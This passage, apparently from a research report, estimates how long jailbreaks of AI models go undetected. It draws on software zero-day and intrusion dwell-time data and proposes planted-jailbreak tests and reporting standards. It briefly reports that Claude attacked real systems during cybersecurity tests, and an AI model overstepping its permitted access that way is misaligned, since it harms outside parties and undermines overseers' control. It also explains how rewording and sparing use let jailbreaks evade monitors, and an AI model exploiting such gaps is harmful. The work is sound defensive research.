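Both studies describe software from before 2017. Good counts of exploited zero-days exist for more recent years, but they don't show how long the attacks lasted. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The counts cover flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed.

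These counts cover only attacks that somebody detected. Charrier and colleagues think their figure for routers and security appliances is too low, because most of these devices can't run the software that would reveal an intrusion. They attribute a fall in browser attacks partly to better defences and partly to attackers who hide better. The number of detected attacks could therefore stay steady while the number of undetected attacks grows.

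One of their cases does give a rough duration. Criminals were exploiting flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite by 9 August 2025, and Google found suspicious activity from as early as 10 July. In late September, the attackers emailed executives to extort money from their companies. By then they had been exploiting the software for at least seven weeks, or about eleven if the July activity was part of the same attack.

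Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports from the same research that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. Exploitation grew by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

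In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, according to Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*. But defenders seem to have gained more from AI so far. Attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July, according to the security company VulnCheck, cited by Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. That share could rise, since attackers had had little time to use the newest flaws and some attacks will have gone unnoticed.

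Faster discovery should eventually shorten the time that flaws stay secret. If the yearly chance of disclosure doubled for every flaw in RAND's collection, the mean time they stay secret would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5. Doubling the total number of disclosures might not have that effect, because many of the extra flaws may be in new code or unknown to attackers. Recorded durations could rise for a while, because an AI tool that uncovers a flaw attackers have exploited since 2020 adds a six-year case to the records that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

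### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Six differences affect how well these figures apply to jailbreaks. Some change the true discovery lag, and others mainly change the lag a developer would measure.

| Feature of jailbreaks | Likely effect on the true lag | Likely effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Central logs | Shorter | Cut off at the retention limit |
| Immediate server-side fixes | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
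| Short model lifetimes | Shorter on each model | Shorter, even if most jailbreaks go undetected |
| Cheap discovery | Shorter for common jailbreaks, unclear for others | Same as the true lag |
| Easy variation | Longer | Too short if the search misses early versions |
| No agreed register | Longer | Hard to compare between developers |

Central logs are the best reason to expect shorter lags. A software vendor usually can't see what happens on its customers' computers, and Bilge and Dumitras could date attacks only because Symantec, an antivirus company, had kept download records. An AI developer can run classifiers on every prompt and answer on its own service, including those from successful jailbreaks. This advantage is weaker where customers hold the logs, and it disappears for models that people download and run themselves. It also depends on how long the logs are kept. If Symantec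 had kept only 30 days of records, Bilge and Dumitras could have measured just one of their 18 attacks in full.

A developer can also fix a jailbreak for all its users at once. Software users install patches late or never, so attackers can keep exploiting a vulnerability on unpatched computers after its disclosure. In the Symantec study, 58% of the antivirus signatures were still detecting attacks at the time of writing. This difference mainly shortens exposure after detection. It might even lengthen some discovery lags, because an attacker who can lose a jailbreak everywhere in a day has a reason to use it sparingly.

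Short model lifetimes cap the lag, but they can also make detection look much better than it is. Suppose detection has a constant hazard, with a mean time to detection of 312 days, as in the Symantec study, and the developer sells each model for 180 days. The developer would detect 44% of the jailbreaks in use from release day, with an average lag of 81 days. The other 56% would still be undetected when the model was retired. If they also worked on its successor, their measured lag would start again from zero, although attackers had already had them for six months.

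Finding a jailbreak is often quick. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, while BUSBY typically spent three weeks on an exploit after it had found the flaw. When many people can find the same jailbreak, someone is likely to report it or use it carelessly. A jailbreak that is quick to find is also less worth protecting than a software flaw, for which Bilge and Dumitras quote prices of up to $250,000. But quick discovery also brings first use closer to the release date, which lengthens the lag if detection doesn't also come sooner. And if there are thousands of narrow jailbreaks, two people may rarely find the same one. The case for shorter lags is weakest for jailbreaks that take an expert months to find, which are the ones most like RAND's exploits.

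Attackers benefit when an attack is easy to vary. Most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras missed escaped detection because the files varied, and a prompt is easier to change than a file. Rewording a jailbreak can hide it from both live detectors and later log searches, so the measured lag can shrink even as the true lag grows.

Jailbreaks have no common register, only partial lists such as 0DIN's. A developer may therefore take longer to learn that a jailbreak reported to a competitor also works on its own model, as may have happened to X with the Inception jailbreak. The lack of a register also makes detection harder to study. Bilge and Dumitras could start their Symantec study from the CVE catalogue, although it is far from complete. Experts told Ablon and Bogart that it held about half the entries of a larger database, which covered 80% to 90% of known flaws. Researchers repeating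 the study for jailbreaks would have no common list and no official disclosure dates.

### How much weight the software figures deserve

The RAND figures shouldn't serve as a starting estimate of the discovery lag, because they measure how long flaws stay secret, not how long attackers use them. They are still a useful warning that a skilled group can keep an exploit to itself for years. The Symantec figure should get a little more weight because it starts with an attack.

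A developer can make that weight explicit by treating the Symantec study as equivalent to *k* jailbreaks of its own. Under a constant hazard, the estimated mean lag is

$$\frac{T + 312k}{n + k}$$

where *n* is the number of exact lags and *T* is the total of all the lags in days, with each right-censored lag entered at its lower bound. The five invented lags in the earlier survival example had *n* = 3 and *T* = 93.

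| Weight given to the Symantec study | Mean lag with those five lags | Mean lag with 30 exact lags averaging 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 days | 31 days |
| One jailbreak | 101 days | 40 days |
| All 18 flaws | 272 days | 136 days |

Giving the study about as much weight as one jailbreak seems reasonable. Logs and short model lifetimes both suggest that 312 days is too long for a typical jailbreak, so the study shouldn't outweigh even a few well-dated cases. With no cases, the formula gives 312 days, which is probably too long but is a safer error than assuming a week.

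The software evidence deserves more attention for the longest lags. A developer could test its safety case by assuming that one jailbreak in ten goes undetected for as long as the Symantec attacks did, 16 of which lasted more than two months. About 9% of all its jailbreaks would then go undetected for more than two months, even if it caught all the others within a week. The software data can't show whether one in ten is the right share, so the developer should also try one in a hundred and one in three.

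## Detection-time measures from security teams, and tests with planted jailbreaks

The Symantec and RAND studies mostly measured time up to a flaw's public disclosure. Security teams that investigate break-ins instead measure time up to detection, which is also where a discovery lag ends. Their usual measure is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is inside a network before anyone notices. Mean time to detect, which some reports call mean time to identify, is the average dwell time over many incidents.

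### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google company that organisations hire after a break-in, publishes the best-known figures on detection time. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks it investigated in 2025. *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers cases handled by Sophos, another security company. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the Ponemon Institute, is instead a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered a data security incident, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the detection time from IBM's report.

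| Publisher | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 | Median dwell time | 14 days |
| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Median dwell time | 3 days |
| IBM and Ponemon | 602 organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Mean time to identify | 183 days |

The organisations in IBM's study took another 64 days on average to contain the breach, a step roughly comparable to fixing a jailbreak. The total time rose to 247 days, the first increase after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

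The longest figure is about 60 times the shortest, partly because a few very long intrusions raise a mean much more than a median. Mandiant's cases from October 2020 to December 2021 had a median of 21 days. But 20% of them lasted between 90 and 300 days and 8% more than a year and a half, half of those over 700 days, as SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* (2022) reports. Even if victims had noticed every other intruder immediately, the mean would have been at least

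$$0.20 \times 90 + 0.04 \times 548 + 0.04 \times 700 \approx 68 \text{ days}$$

The companies also see different intrusions. In the Sophos data, 84% of the organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% of the cases come from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. The median for those customers was two days, compared with five for organisations that called Sophos in to respond to an incident.

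None of the three reports can include an intrusion that nobody has noticed. The longest recorded dwell times may also be underestimates, because investigators need old records to date the break-in. A Mandiant specialist told SecurityWeek that critical data disappear from the records as dwell time increases. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average, and Mandiant warns that the standard 90 days of logs can't show how such an intruder got in. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and some that kept them for only 24 hours.

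### When attackers announce themselves

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 24 in 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021). Between 2019 and 2020, it fell from 56 days to 24, while ransomware grew from 14% to 25% of cases. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, which reveals the intrusion and ends the dwell time. The median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 for all other cases.

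A rough calculation suggests that this change in the mix explains only part of the fall. If dwell times in each group followed an exponential distribution with those medians, raising ransomware's share from 14% to 25% would lower the overall median from about 35 days to 27. Mandiant also credits better detection. But the median fell only in the Americas, from 60 days to 17, and more than 27% of cases there involved ransomware. It rose from 54 days to 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 54 to 76 in the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware had become less common.

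Mandiant now separates attackers' announcements from warnings by outside bodies. The medians below are for 2024 and come from Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*.

| Who raised the alarm | Share of all cases, 2025 | Share of ransomware cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% | 10 days |
| An outside body | 34% | 15% | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 5 days |

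Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives 2025 medians of about nine days for internal detection and 25 for external notification. It puts the 2024 external median at 11 days, which doesn't match Kutscher's 26. The 11-day figure may combine notifications from outside bodies with those from attackers. Until the definitions are clear, the difference between 11 and 25 days isn't good evidence that detection became slower.

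The median detection time can also rise while defenders improve. Organisations detected 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, yet the overall median rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans who obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. Each kind of case had a median of 122 days.

Jailbreakers who post their prompts for attention are the closest equivalent to ransomware attackers. If more hobbyists published jailbreaks on the day they found them, a developer's median lag would fall even if its monitoring did not improve. The developer should therefore report separate lags for jailbreaks that its own staff detected, those that outsiders reported privately, and those that the people using them made public.

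### Three ways to measure a jailbreak's dwell time

The victim of an intrusion may notice it. In the Sophos cases, attackers took data a little over three days after the attack began, and detection followed less than two hours later. A successful jailbreak has no victim in the conversation to notice it, because the only person there wanted the answer. If harm follows months later, its victims may never learn that an AI model was involved.

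Intrusions also have a clearer start than jailbreaks, though it isn't always simple. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and then handed its access to another. A jailbreak can also change hands, and the buyer may first use it long after the inventor did.

For measurement, the most important difference between an intrusion and a jailbreak is that an intruder usually stays on the network. Defenders can find a backdoor on a day when the attacker does nothing, but between uses a jailbreak leaves only old conversations. The developer's monitoring therefore gets a new chance to detect a jailbreak with each use rather than each day. The mean lag follows the earlier formula for the lateness of a log search, with recall replaced by the chance that a use alerts the developer. If that chance is 2%, the monitoring misses an average of 49 uses before it catches one. With the same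 monitoring, the mean lag is about five days for a jailbreak used ten times a day and 343 days for one used once a week.

A developer could adapt dwell time to jailbreaks by measuring:

- The lag per family, from anyone's first success with the jailbreak to its detection. This is the discovery lag.
- The lag per account, from that account's first success to the day the developer connects it with the jailbreak. An account is the closest thing to a single intruder.
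- The number of successful uses before detection.

These can lead to different conclusions. In another invented case, one person succeeds with a jailbreak on day 0 and again every ten days. The developer detects it on day 60 and identifies all the accounts involved at once. In a second version, the person also posts the jailbreak on day 50. From then until day 59, 20 new accounts a day start using it, and each succeeds three times.

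| Measure | Nobody posts it | The user posts it on day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag per family | 60 days | 60 days |
| Median lag per account | 60 days | 6 days |
| Successful uses before detection | 6 | 606 |

The post doesn't change the first measure, makes the second look ten times better, and makes the third about a hundred times worse. A developer that published only the median lag per account would seem to have improved in the version with the post, even though far more people got harmful answers.

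The family lag is the one to use in a safety case because it shows how long the safeguards were vulnerable. The account lag helps judge how far a particular attacker could have got. The count of uses is a better guide than either lag to the scale of misuse, although one answer about a pathogen can matter more than 600 about shoplifting. Time alone is a poor guide to harm in network security too. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant's data show no consistent relationship between dwell time and the effect of a breach.

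A developer who detects one person using a jailbreak should also search for others. Mandiant's investigators have been called in about a conspicuous intruder, such as one using a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and found a stealthier one in the same network. A quarter of the environments they examined for the 2022 report contained more than one group of attackers. Similarly, an attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly may be discovered only because someone else used it carelessly.

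### Planting a jailbreak with a known start date

All three measures depend on when use began, which a developer usually has to estimate. In a planted test, the developer knows the start date because testers record when they begin using an undisclosed jailbreak. The testers don't tell the monitoring team, and the developer waits to see when the team notices.

The idea has a history in software testing, where it is called bug seeding. Leverett and colleagues describe developers deliberately inserting vulnerabilities to measure how quickly their security testers find them. Seeding can also be used to estimate the number of real flaws, just as marked fish are used to estimate a fish population. If testers find 14 of 20 planted flaws, or 70%, and also find 21 real ones, there are about 21 / 0.7 = 30 real flaws in total.

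In network security, Mandiant advises organisations to have red teams imitate current attackers and to measure how long staff take to detect and respond. These exercises also show how fast detection needs to be. Mandiant's own red teams typically reach their objectives in five to seven days, according to SecurityWeek's *The Battle Continues* (2024), while the median intrusion in 2023 went undetected for ten days.

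Clymer and colleagues propose a related test for the imaginary developer in their safety case, but it measures patching. In an ordinary evaluation, a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get through every harmful request on the list before the next daily patch. A real novice could use only a few answers a day, so the evaluation would understate how much patching helps. They therefore propose running the patching process every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most a novice could benefit from in a day, three in their example.

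Red-teamers may find too few jailbreaks to test patching properly, so when they find one, the developer makes several edited versions and gives each to a different red-teamer. Treating each version as a separate "what if" scenario makes the result less dependent on one person's luck. The exercise can show how well patches block variants and how much they slow an attacker down, but not whether monitoring staff would have noticed the original jailbreak, because nobody hides it from them.

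Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers hold drills before release to practise responding to emerging risks. A planted test adds the step before the response, in which someone has to notice that there is a risk. A developer could run one as follows:

1. Managers collect undisclosed jailbreaks from several sources, such as red-teamers and new bounty reports, before the monitoring team hears of them.
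2. They record the accounts, the start dates and the rule for what counts as detection. A blocked prompt shouldn't count unless someone recognises the jailbreak behind it.
3. Testers use the jailbreaks from ordinary-looking accounts, at agreed rates and through every route to the model.
4. A few people who know about the test watch for anyone else using the same jailbreaks.
5. On a date fixed in advance, the managers end the test, reveal the jailbreaks still undetected and fix them.

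Testing every route matters because a fault can stop monitoring entirely. The logging failure on Anthropic's human feedback platforms lasted eleven months. Planted conversations there would have produced no alerts, which would have given Anthropic a reason to check the logging.

Testing with a planted jailbreak means leaving a known jailbreak working, so an outsider could find it during the test and cause harm that the developer could have prevented by fixing it. The developer could block the jailbreak for everyone except the test accounts, but the managers would have to hide the new block from the monitoring team, which may be difficult. Alternatively, the developer could insert planted conversations into the traffic that staff review, without running the jailbreak on the public service. This is safer, but it tests only the part of the monitoring that comes after the insertion point.

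### What 14 finds out of 20 would show

In a hypothetical test, the monitoring team detects 14 of 20 planted jailbreaks within 30 days. The best estimate of the share it would detect in that time is 70%, with an exact 95% interval of 46% to 88% if the plants are independent and equally representative of the jailbreaks that matter. The median lag is therefore probably less than 30 days, but a longer one remains possible because the interval extends slightly below 50%.

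The six misses are right-censored at 30 days. Clymer and colleagues' simulation allowed two months for noticing, and the share of jailbreaks still undetected by then depends on the detection rate after day 30. If the chance of detection each day is constant, 30% of the six would still be undetected after another 30 days, or 9% of the original 20. Using the ends of the interval, that share could be as low as 1% or as high as 29%. But if the six use a trick that the monitoring cannot recognise, it will stay at 30%. A developer that needs the two-month figure can measure it by running the test for two months.

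Even if the team found all 20 planted jailbreaks, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the team detects at least 86% of such jailbreaks in the time allowed. To support a claim of at least 90% at the same confidence, it would have to find 29 out of 29.

Planting several versions of the same jailbreak gives weaker evidence than planting the same number of unrelated jailbreaks. If the 20 plants were five jailbreaks in four versions each, and the team always found either all four versions or none, the test would give only five independent results. Detecting one plant can also put staff on alert for the others. The managers should spread out the start dates and record which detections followed from an earlier one.

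### Does planted use resemble real use?

Testers choose how often to use each jailbreak, and that choice can determine how many are detected. If the testers in the example used each one twice a day, or 60 times in 30 days, 14 detections out of 20 would imply a detection chance of about 2% per use, assuming that every use was equally visible. An attacker who used the same jailbreaks once a week would use each about five times in 30 days, and the same monitoring would detect only about 10% of them, compared with 70% in the test.

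Testers may also be less careful than attackers. Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers with shares in the developer have a reason not to try hard, because a bad result could delay a release. They suggest hiring contractors without shares and paying them a bonus for success. In a planted test, the bonus should reward staying undetected. Contractors still can't use stolen accounts or other illegal methods. In a similar test of account bans, Clymer and colleagues ask experts to adjust the results for this limitation.

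A new test account that sends only jailbreaks is easier to spot than a two-year-old account that mixes them with ordinary work. Having testers use their accounts for normal tasks for several weeks beforehand would help. Testers may also replace the most dangerous requests with stand-ins to avoid producing the real information, and a classifier may score these differently. The developer could check whether its classifiers give the stand-ins and the real requests similar scores.

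Tests with planted jailbreaks leave out detection by outsiders, because testers keep the jailbreaks secret, whereas a developer may learn of a real one from a forum post or a bounty report. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from someone other than its own staff. The time taken to detect a planted jailbreak could therefore be too long an estimate for jailbreaks that spread publicly, but a better guide for those that a few people keep to themselves. To learn about both kinds, a developer could have testers use some planted jailbreaks once a week from a single account and others many times a day from dozens of accounts, and report the two results separately.

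## A worked estimate for one jailbreak

In a new hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on 1 June and recognises a jailbreak of it on 1 September. The developer's logs go back 30 days, to 2 August, and the earliest confirmed use in them is on 5 August. Staff then find a forum post from 20 July with a screenshot of the same exploit working on this model.

A developer that relied only on the logs would report a lag of 27 days. The first three days of the logs contain no matches, but this is weak evidence that use began on 5 August. If people were already using the jailbreak once every two days on average, and the search had a recall of 0.6, there was a 41% chance of finding nothing in those three days.

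Each piece of evidence gives either a date before which first use was impossible, *a*, or a date by which it had happened, *b*. First use must satisfy all of them at once:

$$\max_i a_i \;\le\; F \;\le\; \min_j b_j$$

Here the only *a* is the release on 1 June, and the two *b*s are 20 July and 5 August. First use therefore fell between 1 June and 20 July, and the lag was between 43 and 92 days, longer than the 27-day figure.

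The formula always uses the earliest *b*, however weak the evidence for it, so one bad source can set the limit. The bounds can also contradict each other. If a second post dated 25 May showed the jailbreak working on a model that nobody outside the developer could use until 1 June, then the date, the model or the match must be wrong. The developer should find out which, because averaging the two dates would hide the error.

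### Choosing a single figure

The range doesn't show whether the jailbreak went unnoticed for more than two months, the time that Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer had. To estimate the probability that it did, the developer has to decide how likely each of the 50 possible dates is.

The simplest choice is to treat all the possible dates as equally likely, which gives a median lag of 67.5 days. The developer might instead think that people who find a jailbreak tend to post it soon afterwards. If the chance halves with every ten days before the post, the median falls to 52 days. But attackers often try old jailbreaks on a new model as soon as it comes out, which makes dates near the release more likely.

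| Assumption about first use | Median lag | Rough 80% range | Chance of a lag over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally likely | 67.5 days | 48 to 87 days | 64% |
| Chance halves every 10 days before the post | 52 days | 44 to 72 days | 26% |
| Chance halves every 10 days after release | 83 days | 63 to 91 days | 92% |

All three rows use the same evidence, so a developer that published only "52 days" or only "83 days" would mostly be reporting its own assumption.

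Past lags offer a less arbitrary way to choose the weights. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each possible date *s* is

$$w(s) \propto \pi(s)\, f(D - s)$$

where π(*s*) is the chance that use would begin on that date, *f* the probability density of the discovery lag, and *D* the detection date. Suppose π is the same for every date and lags follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of 31 days, as in the earlier example with five lags, the median for this jailbreak is 58 days. With the Symantec study's mean of 312 days, it is 66, close to the result for equal weights.

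The same reasoning casts some doubt on the ten-day halving. If the halving described detection speed, the mean lag would be about 14 days, and only 5% of jailbreaks would last the 43 days that this one is known to have lasted. The developer would need some other reason for the halving, such as evidence that people post jailbreaks quickly. The Anarchy family is a counterexample to quick posting, because its users kept it off Reddit for 142 days.

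### If the forum post is not what it seems

The lower limit of 43 days depends entirely on the post. If someone edited the post in August to add the jailbreak, the lower limit has to be counted from the logged use on 5 August instead, and the lag could be anything from 27 to 92 days. With equal weights, the median falls by only eight days, to 59.5, but the developer can no longer rule out a lag of a month.

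The estimate can account for the chance that the post is fake. If that chance is one in five, the median lag with equal weights is 66 days, and there is about a 5% chance that the lag was under 43 days.

If the screenshot itself is fake, 20 July is no longer a firm limit. Use before August is still quite likely if a web archive captured the prompt on 21 July and the prompt works when staff replay it on the July version of the model.

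The post might also show a different jailbreak family. If that jailbreak uses the same trick in different words, the post doesn't count under the same-exploit rule, and the range is again 27 to 92 days. The post does count under the technique rule, and the range stays at 43 to 92 days. The developer can report both ranges as long as it says which rule it used for each.

Lastly, the poster may have been a harmless tester. An outside hobbyist's success still counts as first use, but a developer looking for attackers may want the first *malicious* use. If the use on 5 August was malicious, the range for the first malicious use is 27 to 92 days. The days in that range should no longer be weighted equally, because anyone could copy the jailbreak once it was public. If each day from 20 July onwards is ten times as likely as each earlier day, the median is 37 days.

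If the developer invited the tester, it should also check its inbox for a report from the tester in July. Such a report could mean that staff recognised the jailbreak then, which would make 1 September the wrong detection date.

### What to report

Each of these changes moved the estimate, so a reader needs to know about all of them. A short report on the invented case, with some more invented details, could look like this.

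| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Matching rule | Same exploit, any payload |
| Event dated | First success on this model by anyone except staff and invited testers |
| Bounds and sources | No earlier than 1 June (release) and no later than 20 July (forum post, archived on 21 July) |
| Detection | 1 September, by internal monitoring |
| Lag | 43 to 92 days |
| Search coverage and recall | Logs from 2 August to 1 September, covering 90% of traffic. The search found 32 of 40 planted variants, so recall was about 0.72 |
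| Assumptions behind any single figure | Median of 67.5 days if all dates are equally likely, 52 if the chance halves every 10 days before the post |
| Not searched | Deleted logs, zero-retention traffic, logs held by customers, private Discord servers |
| Date of this estimate | 10 September |

The last line is there because dates of first use tend to move earlier. Without it, a reader who finds two reports with different dates can't tell which is newer.

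Publishing this estimate would give attackers little help, since it doesn't include the prompt or explain the technique. The line on unsearched traffic is the most sensitive because it shows where monitoring is weak. A developer could describe those gaps publicly in general terms and give the details to a regulator.

### What developers publish today

The published report closest to this standard is Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, although it does not concern a jailbreak. The disclosure gave the month of the earliest known incidents, the dates of the search and the number of test runs it covered, so readers can calculate the lag. The earliest incidents it reported happened in April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July, 85 to 114 days later. Anthropic later added the incident from January, which it found in August at the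 earliest, at least 182 days after it happened.

| Item | Claude's test incidents | Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak | Inception jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Anthropic | Anthropic | CERT Coordination Center |
| First occurrence | April, later revised to January | Not given | Not given |
| Detection | 24 July for the first three incidents | Not given | Only the dates of notification |
| Search coverage | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Not given | Not given |
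| Recall | Only that a wider search found the same four incidents | Not given | Not given |

The difference may be partly practical, since Anthropic had kept transcripts of its own tests for months, while a developer may have only 30 days of customer traffic. But that doesn't explain the gap for Fable 5, because Anthropic's logs went back to the model's release. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, but it did not promise to estimate when each jailbreak was first used.

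Sometimes the date comes from the press instead. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a source gave Bloomberg that date, while Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access. The group had used a contractor's credentials, so this wasn't a jailbreak either.

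Outside researchers often know when they first got a jailbreak to work, but they may not be free to disclose the date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

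Reporting forms also leave out details that the estimate needs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, or left the version and the route of access to an open-ended box. Without the version, a developer can't tell which release date sets the maximum lag.

### Duties to report when an incident began

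No rule or code appears to require a developer to report when a jailbreak was first used. The closest is the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office the start and end dates of any serious incident, "or best approximations thereof if the precise dates are unclear". If they don't yet have some of the required information, they must say so in the report.

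This is a sensible rule for uncertain dates, but it applies to incidents such as deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak is relevant only as a possible cause of such an incident. The developer must eventually explain any circumvention of its safeguards, but not necessarily in the initial report.

Suppose that on 1 September the developer in the invented case also learns that someone used the jailbreak in a serious cyberattack that began on 10 August. Its initial report would be due within five days, by 6 September, and would give 10 August as the start of the incident, although the jailbreak had worked since 20 July or earlier. If the developer kept deleting logs, by 6 September they would go back only to 7 August, and the record of the use on 5 August would be gone. The Code requires signatories to keep what they gather about an incident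 for at least five years, but this doesn't cover logs deleted before they started gathering.

The European Commission seems aware of the problem. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the Commission's concern that useful information is often lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident. The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal notes that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, a field that would help readers follow a start date that keeps changing. The firm adds that the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is mandatory.

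California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A jailbreak would normally qualify only if it led to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's reporting form must include the incident's date, but the law doesn't require separate start and end dates. It also exempts the reports from public records requests. The state's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

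The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that not every incident needs a report and that reporting thresholds should be clearly defined and based on evidence about harms. Requiring developers to date every minor jailbreak would take up a lot of staff time. But a threshold based on harm leaves out universal jailbreaks that the developer detects before anyone is hurt, and their detection lags are just as useful for a safety case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't.

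A voluntary scheme called SAFE might also have a broader scope. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes draft guidelines under which companies would report AI security incidents regardless of intent and follow up within 90 days on what they had fixed. An Nvidia executive compared the scheme to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, in which investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder.

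Software security already has a suitable format, the Common Security Advisory Framework, which is an OASIS standard for machine-readable reports on software flaws. It has separate fields for the dates of discovery, disclosure and first known exploitation. Each exploitation date must come with the products it applies to and the date the information was last updated. The standard allows several entries, because different organisations may know of different attacks, and suggests using the dates to decide how far back to search for intrusions. The CERT Coordination Center already offers its note on the Inception jailbreak in this format.

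However, the exploitation field is optional. A message in OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) TC* mentions that a few people wanted to leave such fields out, and proposes making this one optional. AI developers have another reason to leave it blank. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a company's records of its models' risks could help someone sue it for negligence. A documented lag of 92 days would be such a record, so a developer may prefer not to calculate the lag unless a regulator asks.
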